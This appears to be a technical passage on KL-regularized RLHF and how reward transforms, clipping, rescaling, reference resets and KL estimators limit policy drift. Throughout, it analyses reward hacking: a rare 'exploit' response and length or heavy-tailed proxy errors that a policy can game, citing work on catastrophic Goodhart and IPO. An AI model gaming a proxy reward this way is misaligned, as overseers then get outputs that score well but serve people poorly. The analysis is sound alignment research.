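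The log-sigmoid nearly eliminates the exploit's advantage in the first row but not in the second, because the log-sigmoid of a score far below zero is almost equal to the score itself. The upper limit rises accordingly, from 1.9 to about 2,600, as the reference policy's average falls. The log-sigmoid's protection therefore depends on where the developer sets the reward model's arbitrary zero.

The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower bound matters when the reward model underrates a good response. If the reward model scored C, the best honest answer, at −20 while A stayed at 0, then at $\beta = 1$ the log-sigmoid would cut C's odds against A by a factor of about 240 million, compared with 1.65 for the sigmoid. The KL penalty does little to prevent the larger cut because removing a rare response barely increases the divergence.

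### A floor without a ceiling

With only a lower bound, there may be no optimal policy at all. Imagine a reference policy that writes one word and then stops with probability one half after each word, so that a response of $k$ words has probability $2^{-k}$. The reward is one point per word. Then

$$Z = \sum_{k\ge 1} 2^{-k}e^{k/\beta} = \sum_{k\ge 1}\left(\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{2}\right)^{k},$$

which is finite only if $e^{1/\beta}$ is less than 2, or $\beta$ is greater than about 1.44. The reference policy averages two words. The optimal policy averages 5.7 words at $\beta = 2$ and 38 words at $\beta = 1.5$. At $\beta = 1.44$ or below, the penalized reward can be made as large as one likes by writing longer responses, so for every policy there is a better one.

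Even when an optimal policy exists, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as responses get longer. A lower bound on the reward doesn't prevent low-scoring responses from losing most of their probability, because that probability is divided by $Z$, which can be very large. At $\beta = 1.5$, the probability of a one-word response falls from 50% to 2.6%.

A maximum length makes $Z$ finite again, but the optimal policy may then produce responses near that limit. With a limit of 1,000 words and $\beta = 1$, its responses average about 997 words.

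### When one response always wins

Unbounded rewards also arise from ordinary preference data. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. The reward difference is therefore the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite if people prefer $y$ every time.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this does to the KL penalty. They consider objectives in which the reward for a response $y$ is the average of $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ over comparison responses $y'$ drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$. Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Choosing the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives ordinary RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model holds.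 It also gives direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model.

Suppose there are two responses and people always prefer the first. The reward difference is infinite, so the odds formula gives the second response a probability of zero. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't change this, because infinity divided by any positive number is still infinity. The penalty therefore has no effect when the preference data are completely one-sided.

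Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent comparisons will all favor it about half the time, so the data will show a preference of 100%. A pair with a single comparison always looks unanimous. Strong but not unanimous preferences also have an outsized effect, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%.

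Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF avoids the worst of this problem by accident, because a reward model trained with regularization underfits the data and gives finite scores even to responses that win every comparison. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

They fix this by setting $\Psi$ to the identity function, which makes the preference probability itself the reward. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). The reward now lies between 0 and 1, so $L$ is at most $1/\beta$ even when every preference is unanimous.

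In the two-response case, suppose the reference policy and $\mu$ both choose each response half the time. The first response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a win probability of $\tfrac12$, and with the second response the other half, when it always wins. Its reward is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac34$, and the second response's reward is $\tfrac14$. The difference is $\tfrac12$, so the optimal policy chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. Under the log-odds reward, the probability is 100% at all three values of $\beta$.

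Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with three possible responses for 18,000 steps. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO pushed its probability to 1 at every $\beta$ they tried. When a response never won, DPO pushed its probability to 0. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. Responses that never win are the more common case in real data, since most responses appear in very few comparisons. These are toy problems, and they left tests on language models to later work.

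The guarantee is also weaker for IPO's training loss than for its objective. For each pair in the data, the loss pushes the winner's log likelihood ratio to exceed the loser's by $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that this controls only the gap within a pair. Multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so both probabilities can drift far from their values under the reference policy. The original proof that the loss has a unique minimum assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can give, which no real dataset does.

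Developers often train in rounds and use each round's policy as the next round's reference policy, which also weakens the bound. The caps multiply, so ten rounds with $L = 1$ allow a factor of $e^{10}$ relative to the original model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that repeated IPO can collapse onto extreme policies when the responses have a clear ranking, and can oscillate when preferences are cyclic. Both problems occur when the updates are aggressive and most of the comparison data comes from the current policy. They also identify settings in which repeated IPO converges.

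### Heavy-tailed errors

In the word-count example, a large enough $\beta$ restored the optimal policy. For some rewards no $\beta$ is large enough, and whether this happens depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(r > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0,$$

which means that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

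Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. Scale up all responses with rewards above $t$ by a common factor until their total probability is $c/t$, and scale down the rest to compensate. These responses are each worth more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

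$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, $-\log P(r>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

The word-count example becomes heavy-tailed if the reward is the square of the number of words, which gives the reference policy an average reward of 6. The table shows the construction with $c = 100$.

| Responses scaled up | Their new total probability | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
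|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 words | 1% | 104 | 0.64 |
| Over 1,000 words | 0.01% | 100 | 0.068 |
| Over 10,000 words | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.0069 |

Even with $\beta = 1{,}000$, the policy in the last row gains 100 in reward with a penalty of only 6.9. If the reward is one point per word, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 69 nats, wherever the threshold is set.

If length is unrelated to quality, the policy in the last row is no better than the reference policy. It still draws 999,999 of every million responses from almost the same distribution as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. When the utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity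 as the divergence goes to zero, while true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They also prove that a language model can implement such a policy token by token.

With light tails, by contrast, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds a similar split between heavy and light tails when one keeps only responses above a high reward threshold. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also finds one for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $n$ grows, true quality falls back to the reference average under heavy-tailed errors, but keeps improving, very slowly, under normally distributed ones.

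The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training with a fixed $\beta$, so true utility could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. In that setup, once the average reward is large, the policy can raise it further by making rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary responses get worse.

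### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed.

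A sample of 16,000 reveals little about responses with a probability of one in a billion, which are the kind the construction relies on. The researchers therefore also used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. Making it 1% of all responses would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

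Later work with stronger attacks is less reassuring. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by feeding it raw token sequences without the prompt. The resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The reward kept rising with divergence, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So a reward can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still have extreme values that optimization finds.

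In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the reward's tail heavy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at $\beta = 1$, and raised the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at the power 8 a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. With the transformed rewards, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. The two scores did not separate as clearly with the untransformed reward. The stronger model is a substitute for human judgment, so the collapse is evidence of lost quality rather than a direct measurement of it.

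They also tried replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm. A few very large ratios then increase the penalty much more. With this penalty, the stronger model's score rose and leveled off. This is consistent with the theory, in which a fixed Rényi divergence limits the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

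### How much reward a given divergence can buy

Bounding the reward closes the same loophole without changing the penalty. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. It is also the share of probability one would have to move to turn one policy into the other. Each unit of probability moved gains at most $R$, the full reward range. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Therefore

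$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}.$$

Mroueh gives the equivalent bound in terms of the largest absolute reward. At 0.0069 nats, the divergence in the last row of the table above, no policy can gain more than 5.9% of the range. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50%, and above 2 nats the bound adds no constraint, since no policy can gain more than $R$.

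Unlike the cap on likelihood ratios, this bound holds for every policy, including one that is far from the optimum after training. For the optimal policy, combining this bound with the earlier limit of $L^2/8$ nats gives a gain of at most $RL/4$, which is a quarter of the range when $L = 1$.

The same argument applies to true quality. If people rate responses from 0 to 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can't change the average rating by more than 0.1, whatever the proxy reward is.

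The gain in expected reward at a given KL divergence can be limited even if the reward has no hard bound. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the gain is at most $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For somewhat heavier tails that still shrink exponentially, the limit has an extra term proportional to the divergence. These limits follow from the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed them. When the reward is exactly normal, the optimal policy exists at every $\beta$ and reaches the first limit, with a gain of $s^2/\beta$. At $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gain is 10 at a divergence of 50 nats.

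### Errors inside the range

If the developer in the squared-length example clips the reward at 100, every response of ten or more words gets the same score. An optimal policy then exists at every $\beta$, and no policy can gain much reward from a tiny divergence. Because responses of ten or more words all score the same, the optimal policy keeps them in their reference proportions, so half of them have exactly ten words.

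Clipping removes the tail, but the reward still favors length over quality. With $\beta = 10$, the share of responses with ten or more words rises from 0.2% under the reference policy to 78% under the optimal one.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) observed this kind of failure with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One of the methods they tested draws many responses from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, which approximates the KL-regularized optimum. As the number of responses grew toward 1,024, accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions improved at first, then typically declined while the proxy reward kept rising.

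Light tails prevent this only if the error is also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but has a large, normally distributed error for mediocre ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest rewards go to mediocre responses. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true quality declined under heavy optimization in earlier experiments, even though the reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

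Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which large gains and losses are rare but matter a great deal. If the developer clips its profits to a fixed interval, all losses beyond the lower limit get the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the largest ones. By contrast, researchers have long clipped score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1, which the paper cites as a case where bounding the reward can do little harm.

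## Why is rescaling the reward the same as changing the KL coefficient?

Clipping narrows the reward range by lowering some rewards and leaving the others unchanged. A developer can also narrow it by multiplying every reward by a constant between zero and one. This has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the KL coefficient.

Take any reward $r$, any positive number $a$ and any constant $b$. Training on the reward $a\,r+b$ with coefficient $\beta$ maximizes

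$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[a\,r+b]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; a\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)+b.$$

The expression in brackets is the objective for the original reward with coefficient $\beta/a$. Multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the two objectives have the same optimal policy. The ratio $\beta/a$ is the effective KL coefficient, and it varies by prompt if $a$ does.

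The range-to-penalty ratio is $L = aR/\beta$ under either description, so we can't infer anything about the permitted drift from the reward range or $\beta$ alone. A reward between 0 and 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ has the same cap as a reward between 0 and 100 with $\beta = 10$, because $L$ is 10 in both cases. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second reward would have an $L$ of 1,000.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models on mathematics problems with a pass/fail reward. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, so $L$ ranged from 20 down to 1. For a number puzzle they used $\beta = 0.005$. With a pass/fail reward, that makes $L = 200$, and $e^{200}$ is about $7 \times 10^{86}$, so the cap places practically no limit on drift.

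### Two ways to get a cap of $e^3$

In the four-response example, clipping the rewards at 3 lowered $L$ from 8 to 3. Multiplying all the rewards by 3/8 also gives $L = 3$, and so does raising $\beta$ from 1 to 8/3. All three changes cap the likelihood ratio at about 20. Rescaling the rewards and raising $\beta$ give the same optimal policy, but clipping gives a quite different one.

| Response | Reference policy | Optimal policy, rewards clipped at 3 | Optimal policy, rewards multiplied by 3/8 |
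|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 66.9% | 83.4% |
| B | 9% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| C | 0.9% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| D (exploit) | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Both methods keep the exploit's probability below 2%. Clipping makes C, the best honest answer, about 15 times as likely as under the reference policy, while shrinking makes it less than three times as likely. Suppose people's ratings of A, B and C would match their rewards of 0, 1 and 3, but people would rate the exploit 0. The average rating is then 0.12 under the reference policy, 0.58 with clipping and 0.20 with shrinking.

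Shrinking the reward multiplies every change in log-odds by 3/8. The odds of C against A grow by a factor of 3.1 instead of 20, and the odds of the exploit against C still grow by a factor of 6.5. With clipping, the odds of C against A still grow by the full factor of 20, and the odds of the exploit against C don't change. A linear rescale therefore lowers the cap by weakening every reward difference, while a nonlinear transform can lower it by weakening only some of them.

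Choosing which distinctions to weaken takes judgment. If D were an excellent answer that deserved its 8, clipping would remove the most valuable comparison in the example, while shrinking would at least keep D ahead of C.

### Changing the coefficient after training

Because a change of scale only multiplies the exponent, a developer with the optimal policy for one coefficient can work out the optimal policy for another without knowing the reward. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the optimum at $\beta$. Its likelihood ratio is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, so raising that ratio to a power $\lambda$ gives $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, up to a constant, and

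$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_\beta(y|x)^{\lambda}.$$

This is a geometric mixture of the two policies. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference policy and $\lambda = 1$ gives the optimum at $\beta$. The cap for the mixture is $e^{\lambda L}$. In the example, $\lambda = 3/8$ turns the policy that gives the exploit 69% of the time into the policy in the last column of the table above.

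Liu, Guo and colleagues proved this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) and built a sampling method, DeRa, on it. Normalizing the mixture over all possible texts is impractical, so DeRa mixes the two models one token at a time. At each step, it adds $\lambda$ times the trained model's logits (the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities) to $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's logits and samples from the result.

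Mixing token by token is only an approximation. Suppose the reference policy starts with X or Y equally often, X ends the response, and Y leads equally often to a good ending or a bad one. The good ending has a reward of $\log 9$ and everything else has 0, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy prefers Y to X by 5 to 1. For $\lambda = 2$, the exact odds are 41 to 1, because the factor of 9 for the good ending becomes 81. The token-level method uses only the odds of the first token and squares them, which gives 25 to 1.

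Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on a summarization model trained at $\beta = 0.1$, using DeRa to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. They used a larger language model to judge the summaries, and the results for the imitations generally agreed with those for models retrained at each coefficient. This held even for $\lambda$ above 1, where the mixture goes beyond the trained model. Smaller coefficients won more comparisons, which showed that 0.1 had been too strict.

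Very large values of $\lambda$ degraded the output. A chat model at $\lambda = 10$ still refused to help forge a credit card, but its sentences began to lose coherence. Another model at $\lambda = 5$, asked to rewrite arguments in natural prose, copied them word for word and added gibberish. DeRa also doubles the time and memory needed for generation, as *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) also notes. One can avoid this overhead by using DeRa to find a good coefficient and then retraining once.

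The same algebra applies to a weighted sum of rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) starts from policies that are each optimal for a different reward at the same $\beta$. It raises each policy to a power $w_i$, where the powers add up to one, and multiplies the results. This gives the optimal policy for the sum of the rewards weighted by $w_i$. The range of a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the ranges, so the combined policy's $L$ is at most the weighted average of the individual policies' $L$ values.

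### Resetting the reference policy

The caps multiply when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference policy, as in repeated IPO. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward and the same $\beta$, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ before normalization. After $m$ rounds,

$$\pi_m(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

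which is exactly the result of one run at $\beta/m$, with a cap of $e^{mL}$ relative to the first reference.

Resets quickly undo the protection that shrinking the rewards provides. In the example with rewards multiplied by 3/8, the exploit makes up 1.9% of responses after one round, 26% after two and 85% after three. With rewards clipped at 3, it makes up 9.7% after three rounds and can never pass 10%, because the ratio of exploit responses to C responses stays at one to nine.

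*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) tested the reset rule on a 9-billion-parameter model that chose an agent's next step from a short list. The two tasks had only 8 and 12 possible steps, so every probability could be estimated by sampling. Training ran for eight rounds with $\beta = 0.375$, and the reference was refreshed after each round. The rule predicts an effective coefficient of $0.375/m$ after round $m$. The measured changes matched coefficients about 3.0 times larger than predicted in one task and 3.5 times larger in the other, so the policy moved only about a third as far along the predicted path as the rule implies.

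Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall to unfinished optimization, since each round had only four update steps. Their other runs support this. The mismatch nearly disappeared with a coefficient of 1.5 or more, where the policy has less far to move. It also disappeared at 0.375 when they raised the product of learning rate and steps per round eightfold. After they corrected for the shortfall with one number per task, the exponential formula predicted the changes in individual probabilities fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89.

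The reference can also change gradually, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*, where Zhang and Ba (2026) replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own past weights. In their simplified model of training, if the reward keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, the gap between the policy and this average settles at a constant size while both keep moving. The penalty then limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far it gets from the original model. Combined with a more accurate estimate of the KL term, the moving average raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%.

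### How training responds to scale

The equivalence says that multiplying both the reward and $\beta$ by 10 should change nothing. This is true of the optimal policy, but it makes the gradient ten times larger, and with plain gradient ascent every step becomes ten times longer. In Zhang and Ba's analysis, training is stable only if

$$\alpha\,\beta f < 1+\eta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $f$ measures how sharply the model's outputs respond to its weights, and $\eta$ is the share of the old average kept at each step. A fixed reference corresponds to $\eta = 1$, so the limit is 2. If the left side was 0.5 before the change, it is 5 afterwards, and training diverges although the target is the same. Dividing the learning rate by 10 restores the original steps.

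Adam and similar optimizers divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which removes most of the common factor, but the factor still affects other parts of training. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a fixed length. When gradients are larger, it may shorten nearly all of them, and a batch with an unusually strong signal then has no more influence than any other. Some algorithms also train a value function, a network that predicts the reward. When rewards are 10 times larger, its squared error grows by a factor of 100, while the policy's gradient grows by a factor of 10. If the two share weights, the prediction task then makes up a larger share of each update.

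Multiplying the reward by 3/8 without changing the KL coefficient should lower the cap, unless the training recipe normalizes rewards, as many do. GRPO, for example, draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant leaves the results unchanged. Shrinking the rewards therefore gives no protection against an exploit. With groups of two, the better response always gets $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, however large the difference between their rewards.

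For large groups, the division turns the objective into $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]/\sigma$ minus the penalty, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards under the policy that generated the group. This is equivalent to training on the raw reward with coefficient $\beta\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ depends on the policy, the effective coefficient changes during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, the success rate still converges to a fixed point. This fixed point is higher than the reference policy's success rate and is determined by that rate and $\beta$.

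*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines several kinds of reward for a medical model, addresses the instability by measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once and then keeping them fixed. This keeps the scale constant, but rescaling all the rewards before the measurement still has no effect, because the standard deviations change by the same factor.

Frozen normalization can also greatly loosen the cap. In the four-response example, the rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.47 under the reference policy, since 90% of responses score 0. Dividing the rewards by 0.47 raises $L$ from 8 to 17 and the exploit's share from 69% to over 99.9%. A rare response with an extreme score barely affects the standard deviation, so normalization does little to limit its effect.

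A controller that adjusts $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at a target, as in some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, cancels out a linear rescaling of the rewards. If the rewards are doubled, the policy drifts further, and the controller raises $\beta$ until the divergence returns to the target. By then $\beta$ has also doubled, and the optimal policy is the same as before. Only a nonlinear transform of the rewards changes the optimal policy. With a target of 0.33 nats, the exploit makes up about 8% of responses under the original rewards, at any linear scale, and 1.5% if the rewards are clipped at 3.

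### When the KL term is not the KL penalty

All of this assumes that the training code penalizes the intended KL divergence. Code usually estimates the divergence from sampled responses. The simplest estimator, k1, is $\ell$, the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference. Another, k3, is $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$, which usually varies less and is never negative. Both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the current policy's responses.

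Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an accurate estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. The policy affects both which responses are produced and the number computed for each one, but automatic differentiation of the estimate captures only the second effect. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) work out how this affects each estimator.

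If the code differentiates k1 as part of the loss, the average gradient of k1 is exactly zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty then only adds noise. Training behaves as if $\beta$ were 0, whatever value the developer chose, and policy drift has no cap.

If k3 is part of the loss, as in GRPO, the gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same conclusion about GRPO. For a single choice among fixed options, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under the swapped penalty as

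$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{c-r(x,y)},$$

where the constant $c$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. The scale equivalence still holds, since its proof works for any penalty. The cap $e^L$, the geometric mixtures and the reset rule all depend on the exponential form, and they fail.

In the example with rewards clipped at 3, this formula makes C and the exploit 66 times more likely, although $e^3$ is only 20. The gap can be much larger with a pass/fail reward. Failing answers keep less than $1/L$ of the total probability, so passing answers get more than $1 - 1/L$, however rare they were. For $L = 10$, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion attempts would rise above 90% if it were the only one to pass. Under the intended penalty, it would reach only 0.002%. In practice, training can only reinforce responses that it samples,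 so it would probably never find such an answer. But it could find and reinforce a passing exploit that turns up once in ten thousand samples.

Language models choose many tokens in a row, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly. GRPO applies k3 to each token separately, and Tang and Munos show that the result isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. They also found that the swap made little difference when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics stayed close to its reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. But when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from it, k3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

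One can also subtract the estimate from the reward, and the algorithm then treats it like any other part of the reward. Shah and colleagues compared both placements on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
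| k3 | Loss | Swapped penalty, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward scored higher on every test. At $\beta = 0.05$, it beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. Shah and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference, but they recommend the correct gradient as the default. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, which reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of half the squared log ratio, $\ell^2/2$, which is correct on average.

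The correct gradient of the whole-response objective penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it, which adds a lot of noise when a chain of reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Zhang and Ba found that this penalty didn't help on reasoning and agent tasks with reliable rewards, and they recommend penalizing each token only for its own divergence. That may well train better models, but the cap $e^L$ applies to the whole-response objective, so a developer who follows their advice can't rely on it.

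Large training runs often learn from responses that a slightly older version of the policy produced, and in that case none of the four options in the table has a correct gradient. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that such updates can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in either of two ways. One is to reweight whole responses by how much more likely the current policy is to produce them, which is very noisy for long texts. The other is to combine the KL penalty with a baseline, a number subtracted from every response's score, equal to $\beta\log Z(x)$. At the optimum, a response's reward minus $\beta$ times its log likelihood ratio equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, so after the subtraction every response contributes nothing to the update, regardless of which policy produced it.

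## How does a nonlinear reward transform act like a different KL penalty for each prompt?

Rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing $\beta$ for each prompt separately. If training replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with $a(x)\,r(x,y)+b(x)$, where $a(x)$ is positive, the effective KL coefficient for prompt $x$ is exactly $\beta/a(x)$, because every response to the prompt shares the same $a(x)$ and $b(x)$.

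A nonlinear transform, such as a clip or a sigmoid, has no single $a(x)$, because it shrinks some reward differences more than others. It still has a definite effect on any two responses. If $f$ is the transform and $r$ and $r'$ are the raw rewards of $y$ and $y'$, the odds of $y$ against $y'$ change by a factor of $\exp((f(r)-f(r'))/\beta)$. Training on the raw rewards would change the odds by the same factor if the coefficient were

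$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(y,y') = \beta\,\frac{r-r'}{f(r)-f(r')}.$$

The effective KL coefficient for a pair of responses equals $\beta$ divided by the average slope of $f$ between their rewards, or about $\beta/f'(r)$ when the rewards are nearly equal. Where $f$ is flat, as it is above a clip level, the coefficient is infinite and the odds between the two responses stay at their reference value.

The cap depends on only one pair of responses, the highest- and lowest-scoring. For the transformed reward, $L$ is the raw reward range $R$ divided by the effective coefficient between these two responses.

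### When one number describes a whole prompt

If all the responses to a prompt have similar scores, $f$ is nearly a straight line over that range, and one effective KL coefficient describes the whole prompt. For the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, moving the score by $\delta$ changes the slope by a factor of at most $e^{\delta}$. If a prompt's scores all lie within 0.2 of each other, the effective coefficients of its response pairs differ by at most 22%. If the scores spread over 3 points, the coefficients can differ by a factor of 20.

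The scores in the four-response example span 8 points, and a single effective KL coefficient describes the transform very poorly there. The table gives effective coefficients for the log-sigmoid at $\beta = 1$, first with the original scores and then with every score lowered by 8 points.

| Pair | Raw gap | Effective coefficient, scores 0, 1, 3, 8 | Effective coefficient, scores −8, −7, −5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
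| A and B | 1 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 2 | 7.6 | 1.00 |
| C and D (exploit) | 5 | 104 | 1.16 |
| A and D | 8 | 11.5 | 1.09 |

For the original scores, no single KL coefficient on the raw rewards reproduces the log-sigmoid's optimal policy. A coefficient of 11.5 would give the same odds of D against A, but it would raise the odds of C against A by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 1.9 under the log-sigmoid. For the lower scores, a single coefficient of about 1.1 approximates the policy fairly well.

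### Slopes of the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid

Let $d$ be a response's score minus a reference score. If the reference score belongs to an actual response, then under the Bradley–Terry model $q = \sigma(d)$ is the probability that people prefer the new response to that one. The log-sigmoid has slope $1-q$ and the sigmoid has slope $q(1-q)$, so their local effective coefficients are

$$\frac{\beta}{1-q} = \beta\,(1+e^{d}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\beta}{q(1-q)} = \beta\,(2+e^{d}+e^{-d}).$$

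| Score relative to reference, $d$ | Chance of being preferred, $q$ | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 1.05β | 22β |
| 0 | 50% | 2β | 4β |
| 3 | 95% | 21β | 22β |

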